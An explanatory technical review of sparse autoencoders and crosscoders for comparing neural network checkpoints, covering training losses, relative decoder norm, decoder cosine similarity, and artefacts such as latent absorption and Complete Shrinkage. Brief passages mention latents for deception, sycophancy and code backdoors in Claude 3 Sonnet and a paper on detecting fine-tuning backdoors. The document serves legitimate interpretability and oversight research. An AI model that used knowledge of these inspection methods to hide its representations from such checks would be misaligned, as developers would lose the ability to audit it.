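# Crosscoders and sparse autoencoders for tracking features across neural network checkpoints

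## Features, sparse dictionaries and the problem of comparing checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of a neural network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A base model and a version later fine-tuned from it also count as two checkpoints. Model diffing means finding what changed inside the network between two checkpoints, rather than what changed in its outputs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and crosscoders are tools for this. Both learn a dictionary, which is a long list of directions. A few of these directions at a time are enough to approximately rebuild the network's internal state on a given piece of text. If the directions correspond to things the network really represents, an investigator can use them to see what the network has gained or lost.

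*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of comparing model versions to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The hope was to check a new model for safety the way programmers review software, by looking at what had changed since the last release. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into 4,096 more readable units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) arrived at the method independently. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder a few months later, in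 a note they labelled preliminary.

Developers can already monitor a training run with the loss curve and behavioural tests. The loss curve averages prediction error over all the training text, so a new ability that matters only in rare contexts barely moves it. Behavioural tests are more specific, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, and they detect a change only once it affects the output. Comparing a model's internals at two checkpoints could in principle show which representations formed between them, without anyone having to name them in advance. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found dictionary entries for backdoors in code, deception and sycophancy, among many others. A developer would like to know when in training such entries arise, and whether a round of fine-tuning strengthened them. The same researchers warn that knowing about lies differs from being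 able to lie, and both differ from lying, so an entry for deception is not in itself cause for alarm. Research on training dynamics has mostly not provided this kind of comparison. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier studies for following isolated abilities or taking static snapshots.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its own contribution. The update rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is

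$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens in the context, and the feed-forward term comes from a small network that processes each token's vector on its own. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token, whether someone takes it from the residual stream or from inside a feed-forward network.

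A feature is a property of the input or context that researchers think the model represents as a direction in its activations. On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. There is no reason to expect each feature to have its own coordinate in the residual stream, though that would be the most convenient arrangement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply an invertible linear map to such a vector, undo the map in the weights that read from it, and end up with the same model but completely different coordinates. Inside a feed-forward network, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which gives those coordinates, the neurons, a special status. Even there, neurons that respond to only one feature are rare in language models. Bricken and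 colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny model to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was active. When the features were nearly always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but this matters less for rare features because they are seldom active at the same time. *From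 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Superposition has room for many features because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks.

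Superposition may not be the only cause of unreadable neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried training models with extremely sparse activations, which rules superposition out, and still got neurons that responded to unrelated things. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. Whichever cause dominates, anyone who wants to interpret the network has to look for directions instead of neurons, and has to do it after training.

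### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE searches for those directions. It is a small network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train on a large sample of a model's activations while leaving the model alone. In the form that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes, for each element $i$ of the dictionary,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

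and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each element of the dictionary is called a latent. The dot product of $x$ with the encoder vector $w_i$ measures how far $x$ points in the direction of $w_i$. The bias $b_i$ acts as a threshold, and the ReLU turns negative results into zero, so most latents are exactly zero for most tokens. The number $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation. When a latent is on, it adds its decoder vector $d_i$, scaled by $f_i(x)$, to the reconstruction. Every reconstruction also includes the same constant, $b_{\text{dec}}$. The number of latents, $F$, is normally much larger than the dimension of $x$.

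Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Big]$$

averaged over activations. The squared distance rewards a faithful reconstruction. The sum is the L1 penalty, under which every active latent costs its activation value times the length of its decoder vector. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate: raise it and fewer latents fire, at the cost of a worse reconstruction. The length factor closes a loophole. Without it, training could shrink all the activation values, lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate, and lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity.

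Sparsity makes the problem solvable. With more latents than dimensions, countless combinations of decoder vectors add up to the same $x$, and only the preference for few active latents selects among them. Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity directly. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ strongest latents for each token and set the rest to zero, while BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch. Neither needs a penalty on decoder length.

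On Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore lie outside the dictionary, and a change between checkpoints in that remainder will not show up in any latent. Making the dictionary larger does not solve this by itself, since about 65% of the latents in the largest of the three dictionaries never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

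### Why a latent is not a feature

Many papers, including several of those above, use "feature" for both something in the model and an element of the dictionary. Comparing checkpoints requires separate names for the two. Here, a feature is part of the model, if it exists at all, and a latent is a dictionary element the SAE learned, which may or may not match a feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the ideal as a one-to-one correspondence between latents and concepts. Real dictionaries fall short of this in several ways, each of which can be mistaken for a change in the model.

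A dictionary can lack a latent for something the model represents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the inserted latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If a latent like this appears only in a later checkpoint's dictionary, the earlier checkpoint may already have had the feature.

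Latents also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would cover them, but a larger dictionary can learn nine, one for each combination, because "blue square" then needs one active latent instead of two. Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other pieces. A new latent for a combination is therefore only weak evidence that the model has learned something new.

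Absorption is the problem most likely to mislead someone comparing checkpoints. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) documented it in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seems to detect tokens beginning with S but does not fire on the token "short". The model can still spell the word, and a simple linear classifier can still find the first-letter information in the activations. A separate latent for the word "short" had absorbed a component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching that latent off weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from it. Absorption happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse, and whenever one property implies another, the SAE can represent both with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues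 found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

If the "starts with S" latent fires on "short" at one checkpoint and not at the next, the model may have stopped representing the letter, or the dictionary may have redistributed the same information among its latents. The latent's activations look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires examining the model's activations directly.

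### Two dictionaries trained on the same thing

One way to compare two checkpoints is to train an SAE on each and see which latents differ. The latents have no natural order, so latent 4,017 in one dictionary does not correspond to latent 4,017 in the other. This particular problem is easy to fix with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, which finds the one-to-one pairing that maximises the average cosine similarity between matched vectors.

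Latents that have no match are harder to deal with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed for the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs of about 32,000 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 30% between SAEs of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

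These figures give the error rate of the naive comparison when nothing has changed. Someone who trained separate SAEs on two identical copies of that Pythia checkpoint would find 58% of the latents unmatched. With two different checkpoints, some latents are unmatched because the model changed and others because the SAEs were initialised differently, and the matching score alone cannot separate them. Checking whether an unmatched latent makes sense does not help much either, because Paulo and Belrose found unmatched latents with clear, high-scoring explanations, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

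The severity of the problem depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is less severe than the earlier figures, but the model and dictionary size differ, and this study matched latents by their decoder vectors only. In the comparison of SAE types below, "almost never" means in at most 5% of the other runs and "almost always" means in at least 95%. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

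| SAE type (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Reappear almost never | Reappear almost always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The L1 penalty improves stability but worsens reconstruction. Longer training does not remove this trade-off. With ten billion training tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents still almost never reappeared.

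Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents tend to fire on surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and that removing them hurts reconstruction far less than removing stable ones. Together, however, the unstable latents span much the same subspace in every run. A synthetic test suggests why. The researchers built artificial activations in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. An unmatched latent may therefore be one of many equally good descriptions of something that both checkpoints contain, rather than noise, though the researchers do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

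The low average impact of unstable latents is only partly reassuring to someone looking for a specific change. Unstable latents also fire on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a newly learned behaviour with a narrow trigger would probably appear among the rarely firing latents too.

### Three ways round the difficulty

One could train many SAEs on each checkpoint and keep only the latents that recur, but this multiplies the compute needed for every comparison. Current methods avoid using independent dictionaries.

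A crosscoder, or shared dictionary, is a single set of latents trained on the activations of both checkpoints at once. Each latent has one activation value but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. Xu and colleagues instead carry a dictionary forward, initializing each checkpoint's SAE from the trained SAE of the previous checkpoint so that each latent keeps its index. A fixed dictionary is an SAE trained once and applied unchanged to later checkpoints to see which latents fire differently on the same text. Lindsey and colleagues discuss this option for base models and their fine-tuned versions.

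Each of these methods numbers latents the same way across checkpoints. None of them guarantees that a latent is a feature, and each can produce, in a different way, differences between checkpoints that are not in the model. In a crosscoder, these false differences originate in how training sets the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors.

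## Training one dictionary on two checkpoints

Each training example for a crosscoder is a pair of activation vectors, one from each checkpoint, recorded at the same layer and token as both checkpoints process the same text. The dictionary can only describe what appears in these pairs, so the choice of layer and text limits what the comparison can find.

### Choosing the layer and the text

Most published comparisons use the residual stream at a middle layer. Lindsey and colleagues did so with Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B because they expected the richest representations there. They cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers. A middle-layer crosscoder may therefore miss part of the change, and Minder and colleagues list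 the restriction to middle layers as a limitation.

Layer numbers are easy to get wrong. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) describe their crosscoder for the same two Gemma models as reading the input of layer 14, which is the output of layer 13.

To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers usually train the dictionary on a mix of general text and chat transcripts. Kissane and colleagues used 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a public text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations between people and chatbots. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used an equal mix of web text and the same chat data. For narrower fine-tuning, Minder and colleagues added text from the fine-tuning domain. They compared Gemma's chat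 model with a medical version of it on 50 million tokens of chat and 39 million tokens of medical text. They also compared two reasoning models on equal amounts of chat and reasoning traces.

Training produces a latent for a feature only if that latent reduces reconstruction error on the training text, so a feature that is never active there will not get one. Adding text that resembles the fine-tuning data makes the crosscoder more likely to pick up what the fine-tuning changed. But choosing that text requires knowing what the fine-tuning was about, which reduces the advantage of a method meant to find changes nobody has named. Leaving such text out may have only a modest effect when the fine-tuning was broad. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, removed the chat transcripts from a comparison of a base model with an assistant and found only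 about 20% fewer exclusive latents. There is no reason to expect a similarly small loss for a behaviour with a rare trigger.

### Chat template tokens

Chat models process conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. A base model has not learned to use these tokens, but training a crosscoder requires running both checkpoints on the same text.

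Kissane and colleagues avoided the chat template because they found that it often broke the base model. Instead, they labelled the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" for both models. Using the template only for the chat model would have put different tokens in front of the text at each checkpoint. They suspected that leaving it out had a drawback, since some chat-specific features may fire mostly on the template's special tokens.

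Minder and colleagues kept Gemma's chat template, and their results suggest that removing it discards the tokens where much of the chat behaviour is concentrated. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on template tokens. They also ran the base model's activations through the remaining layers of the chat model, substituting the chat model's own activations only at template tokens. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the real chat model's as those they got by instead adding the more chat-specific half of the tested latents at every token.

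Keeping the template creates a different problem. If the base model's activations on an unfamiliar token are abnormal, a latent that fires there may reflect the token's unfamiliarity more than anything the chat model learned. Minder and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama 3 models, whose embeddings for some template tokens are very different from Gemma's. They replaced those tokens with ordinary text, using a double line break for one marker and a row of four hash signs for two others. Both checkpoints then process familiar tokens, but the chat model's input no longer exactly matches the format used in fine-tuning.

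Each of these options has drawbacks. For a chat comparison, the evidence favours keeping the turn markers in some form and reporting how much of each latent's activity falls on them. Minder and colleagues report this share for the individual latents they describe, so a reader can judge whether a latent labelled "requests for a summary" responds to those requests or mostly to the end of the user's turn.

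### Pairing and normalising the activations

Two checkpoints from one training run normally share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so their activations line up one to one. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to align the tokens of Llama and Qwen before comparing the two models. Kissane and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and shuffled the activations before training. They left out the first token of every sequence, a marker for the start of the text, because activation vectors at that position tend to be unusually long and they feared that these would destabilise training or use up latents.

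Differences in activation length between checkpoints also matter. Suppose checkpoint B's activations are 1.2 times as long as checkpoint A's and otherwise identical. Errors at B then count 1.44 times as much in a squared loss, and a latent that both checkpoints use equally will have a longer decoder vector at B. Minder and colleagues found this in Gemma, where the chat model's activations were longer and shared latents tended to have longer decoder vectors for the chat model. When Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders across the layers of one model, they normalised each layer separately so that all layers contributed comparably to the loss, and the same reasoning applies to checkpoints. Dividing each checkpoint's activations by their average length removes the effect. It also removes any uniform growth in activation length from the comparison, so the two averages are worth recording.

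### One encoder, two decoders

Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the activations of the two checkpoints on the same token. The crosscoder computes a single activation for each latent $i$ from both of them:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i^A \cdot x^A + w_i^B \cdot x^B + b_i\big)$$

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with that checkpoint's own decoder vectors and constant term:

$$\hat{x}^A = b_{\text{dec}}^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B = b_{\text{dec}}^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

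A crosscoder trained on two checkpoints is an SAE on their concatenated activations. Some crosscoders average the two encoder terms instead of adding them, but this makes no real difference because the encoder weights can absorb the factor of two.

Because $f_i$ is the same for both checkpoints, a latent that fires contributes to both reconstructions. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* uses this to explain why decoder lengths carry information. If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, any contribution its latent makes to the base model's reconstruction is an error, and training should shorten the base decoder vector towards zero. The encoder has no such restriction, so a latent whose decoder vector is near zero at checkpoint A may still take part of its input from A's activations, and computing its activation on new text requires running both checkpoints.

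The full loss, in the form that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give for two models, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x^A-\hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B-\hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)\Big]$$

The crosscoder loss differs from the SAE loss in only two ways. It includes a reconstruction error for each checkpoint, and its sparsity penalty uses the sum of each feature's two decoder vector lengths instead of a single length.

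Minder and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK version. It ranks latents across the batch by their activation times the sum of their two decoder lengths, and keeps an average of 100 per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this ranking, so the latents active on a token no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

Both the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders need carefully chosen starting weights. Minder and colleagues gave the two checkpoints identical initial encoder and decoder weights, so every latent began fully shared and any difference had to come from training. They set the initial decoder lengths to 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for BatchTopK, except on Llama 3.1 8B, where BatchTopK needed 0.3. They report that the choice of initial length was crucial for convergence.

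The same equations work for more than two checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own encoder term and set of decoder vectors, so the compute grows with every checkpoint added.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder penalty uses the sum of the two decoder norms, $\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|$. Treating the crosscoder as an SAE on concatenated activations would suggest using the norm of the concatenated decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2 + \|d_i^B\|^2}$. The difference matters most when one of the decoder vectors is short. For a latent with decoder norm 1 at checkpoint B and 0.1 at checkpoint A, the sum is 1.1 and the joint norm is about 1.005. Removing the short vector reduces the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only about 0.005, so only the sum creates much pressure to remove it during training.

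A simple case makes this precise. Hold a latent's activations fixed, and suppose that A's activations contain the latent's direction with strength $c$, meaning that they contain $c$ times $f_i$ of it after the other latents have made their contributions. If the decoder vector at A has length $a$ along that direction, the part of the loss that depends on $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,(c-a)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]\,a$$

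and the best length is

$$a = \max(0,\; c-\tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]}$$

The penalty subtracts $\tau$ from both decoder lengths, and sets a length to zero if the strength is at or below $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, strengths of 1 at B and 0.3 at A give lengths of 0.9 and 0.2. If the strength at A is only 0.1, the length at A is 0. A penalty on the joint length barely increases as $a$ first rises above zero, provided the vector at B is long, so any positive strength at A leaves a positive length.

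The sum thus encourages exclusive latents by removing the small residual vectors that noise and interference would otherwise produce, so that the result is exactly zero. The same mechanism also produces false exclusive latents, as in the case with strengths 1 and 0.1, where checkpoint A does contain the direction.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that using a joint length does not produce model-specific latents. Another reason Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum is that it keeps the crosscoder's loss comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs. They acknowledge that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and suggest that it may be preferable when neither model-specific latents nor comparison with separate SAEs matters.

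Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that standard crosscoders also have the opposite bias, towards shared latents. Their claim is compatible with that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues because it concerns a different step. The penalty acts on the two lengths of a latent that already exists, but the dictionary's limited size also restricts which features get a latent at all. Shared features have an advantage there because they reduce the error at both checkpoints. In Minder and colleagues' example for BatchTopK, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 on each model beats an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 on one model. A crosscoder with too few latents may therefore fail to represent small real differences, even while the penalty creates false ones.

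Some dictionaries called crosscoders lack the summed penalty. The crosscoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) encodes the joined activations of a base and a fine-tuned model, but the penalty in its stated loss depends only on the latent activations, not on decoder length. That penalty does not push weak decoder vectors to zero, so this crosscoder's decoder lengths are not comparable with those of Lindsey and colleagues.

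### Relative decoder norm

After training, each latent has two decoder lengths, and relative decoder norm condenses them into one number between 0 and 1. Two formulas are in use. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one length by the sum. Written so that 1 means exclusive to checkpoint B, their formula is

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger of the two lengths:

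$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^B\| - \|d_i^A\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|,\, \|d_i^B\|)}\right)$$

Both measures give 0 for a latent exclusive to A, 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for a latent exclusive to B, but they differ between these points. With lengths of 1 at B and 0.2 at A, the first gives $R = 1/1.2 = 0.83$, and the second gives $\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.8) = 0.90$. If B has the longer vector and $r$ is the shorter length divided by the longer, then $R = 1/(1+r)$ and $\Delta = 1 - r/2$, so either can be converted to the other.

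| Length at A when length at B is 1 | One length over the sum ($R$) | Difference over the maximum ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.053 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Thresholds for calling a latent exclusive to one model do not carry over between formulas. Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive to the chat model from 0.9 upwards on their scale, which allows a base decoder vector up to a fifth as long as the chat one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, to whom Jiralerspong and Bricken attribute the first formula, use a threshold of 0.95. On that scale, the shorter vector can be at most about a nineteenth as long as the longer one. Under the looser rule, more latents in the same dictionary will count as exclusive, so a count means little unless its author states both the formula and the threshold. *Delta-Crosscoder*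 and Minder and colleagues both credit their formula to Lindsey and colleagues, so that citation does not identify which formula a paper uses.

Even the latents most biased towards one model almost always have a nonzero decoder vector for the other. In a standard BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the 500 latents most biased towards Llama averaged 0.89 on the first scale, which corresponds to a Qwen vector roughly an eighth as long as the Llama vector. They say a decoder length of exactly zero almost never occurs in standard crosscoders.

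### Decoder cosine similarity

Relative decoder norm tells an investigator how strongly a latent contributes to each reconstruction, but not whether it contributes in the same direction. That requires the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors:

$$\cos_i = \frac{d_i^A \cdot d_i^B}{\|d_i^A\|\,\|d_i^B\|}$$

A cosine similarity near 1 between a latent's two decoder vectors means that the latent has nearly the same direction at both checkpoints. A value near zero or below means that it fires on the same tokens but contributes a different direction to each reconstruction. The measure is only useful for shared latents, because a latent specific to one checkpoint has a decoder vector with almost no length at the other, and the direction of such a short vector is mostly noise.

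Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret a low cosine similarity as a sign that both models have a feature but use it differently. They tested this on artificial activations and found, as expected, that rotating the shared features further between the two models lowered the cosine similarities. In real models, they found that shared latents with low similarity often fire on a single token in a specific context, which makes them easier to inspect than many exclusive latents. These latents are also evidence of a difference between the models that relative decoder norm alone would miss.

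This interpretation requires the two checkpoints to use the same coordinates. A fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the base model, so their directions can be compared. Two models trained from different random starts don't share coordinates, so a cosine similarity between their directions is not informative by itself. Checkpoints far apart in one pretraining run fall between these cases. Even with shared coordinates, a latent could combine two different features, one from each checkpoint, that happen to occur on the same tokens. Its two directions would then have a low cosine similarity even if neither feature's use had changed.

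The share of aligned latents also depends on the sparsity rule. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as shared if it fell between 0.4 and 0.6 on their scale. In their L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder for the same two models.

### Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model to see whether it would separate shared latents from latents for things the model learned or forgot in fine-tuning. The histogram of relative decoder norms had three clear peaks, one for each model and one in the middle. The two models had between four and five thousand exclusive latents each, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary.

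Some of the exclusive latents matched expectations. Several latents exclusive to the base model represented human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, and one fired on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. A base model trained on web text containing such dialogues would plausibly represent them, and fine-tuning would plausibly replace those representations with something else.

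In almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. In a few thousand, their similarity was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate this in depth. This group is about as large as either model's set of exclusive latents, so a report that lists only exclusive latents may omit a large part of the crosscoder's results.

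The researchers had strong reservations about these results and called the overall picture mixed. They had chosen the examples by hand, and most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, although those active on a particular token of interest often were. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later offered a partial explanation. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. An exclusive latent reduces the error of only one model, so it has to fire more often to justify using one of the dictionary's limited number of latents, and it can do so by covering several things.

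The three peaks are weaker evidence of a clear-cut difference between the models than they seem. The summed penalty pushes short decoder vectors to zero, so it tends to produce the outer peaks even without such a difference. Lindsey and colleagues did not report testing whether the base model's activations lacked what the fine-tuned model's exclusive latents represented.

### The Gemma 2 2B replication

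Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers could not check these results directly. In October 2024, Kissane and colleagues published the weights and training code of a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Position | Residual stream, input of layer 14 |
| Latents | 16,384 |
| Training activations | 400 million |
| Batch size | 4,096 |
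| Learning rate | 0.00005 |
| L1 coefficient | 2 |
| Initial decoder length | 0.08 |

They chose these values from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained about 78% of the variance at both checkpoints. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model. Measured against setting the activations to zero, the reconstruction recovered about 95% of the loss. This percentage makes the reconstruction look better than it is because, judging by these figures, zeroing this layer raises the loss by more than 10. The team considered the crosscoder usable for research, with substantial room for improvement.

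The main pattern replicated. Relative decoder norms fell into three groups, and the vast majority of shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, though some again had very low or negative similarity. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to Claude or Anthropic's data, but it could still be an artefact of the method, since both teams used the same kind of loss.

Lindsey and colleagues found similar numbers of exclusive latents for both models, but Kissane and colleagues found about 225 for the chat model and 60 for the base model. They could not tell whether Gemma or their training setup caused the imbalance. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found near-identical numbers in their own models but could not reproduce that symmetry with simple artificial data. They concluded that it probably comes from their particular models or training setup and is not inherent to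 crosscoders. Minder and colleagues later recounted the latents in the same published Gemma crosscoder, using their own formula and cut-offs, and got 265 for the chat model and 98 for the base model. They also suggest that the absence of the chat template and the small dictionary may explain why this crosscoder has so few chat-exclusive latents.

Kissane and colleagues examined only a handful of latents, picking the most interesting. One latent exclusive to the chat model seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. One exclusive to the base model seemed to fire when the assistant begins to respond. The shared latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE. For example, one fires at the end of an acronym in parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

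The team speculated that fine-tuning may need to replace outdated representations of conversations. A commenter on the post suggested another explanation for a latent exclusive to the base model, which is that fine-tuning might have made the feature active on every token. The decoder's constant term can supply a contribution that never varies, so no latent is needed for it. The crosscoder would then show the feature as lost even though it is always active in the chat model.

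## Exclusive latents that are not real differences

When a latent's decoder vector has a near-zero norm at checkpoint A, the crosscoder barely uses that latent to reconstruct A's activations, but those activations may still contain whatever the latent represents. Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the summed L1 penalty produces such latents, which they named Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. They also devised Latent Scaling, which tests for both by examining the activations directly. In their L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, about two-thirds of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

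### Complete Shrinkage

The summed penalty subtracts a fixed amount from both of a latent's decoder lengths. Complete Shrinkage occurs when this brings one of them to zero, although that checkpoint's activations contain the latent's direction. For a latent whose activation is 1 whenever it fires, the amount is $\lambda/2$, so a checkpoint that contains the direction with strength $b$ gets a decoder vector of length

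$$n=\max(0,\;b-\lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, the penalty subtracts 0.4 from every decoder length, to a minimum of zero. A feature with strength 1.0 at checkpoint B and 0.35 at checkpoint A gets decoder lengths of 0.6 and 0, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 1. The latent looks exclusive to B, although A contains the feature at about a third of the strength. A's share of the feature becomes part of A's reconstruction error.

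The table shows this case and three others, using Minder and colleagues' formula for relative decoder norm. The last column gives the value the same feature would have without a training penalty on length.

| Strength at B | Strength at A | Lengths at B and A | Relative norm with penalty | Relative norm without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.60 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.60 and 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
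| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

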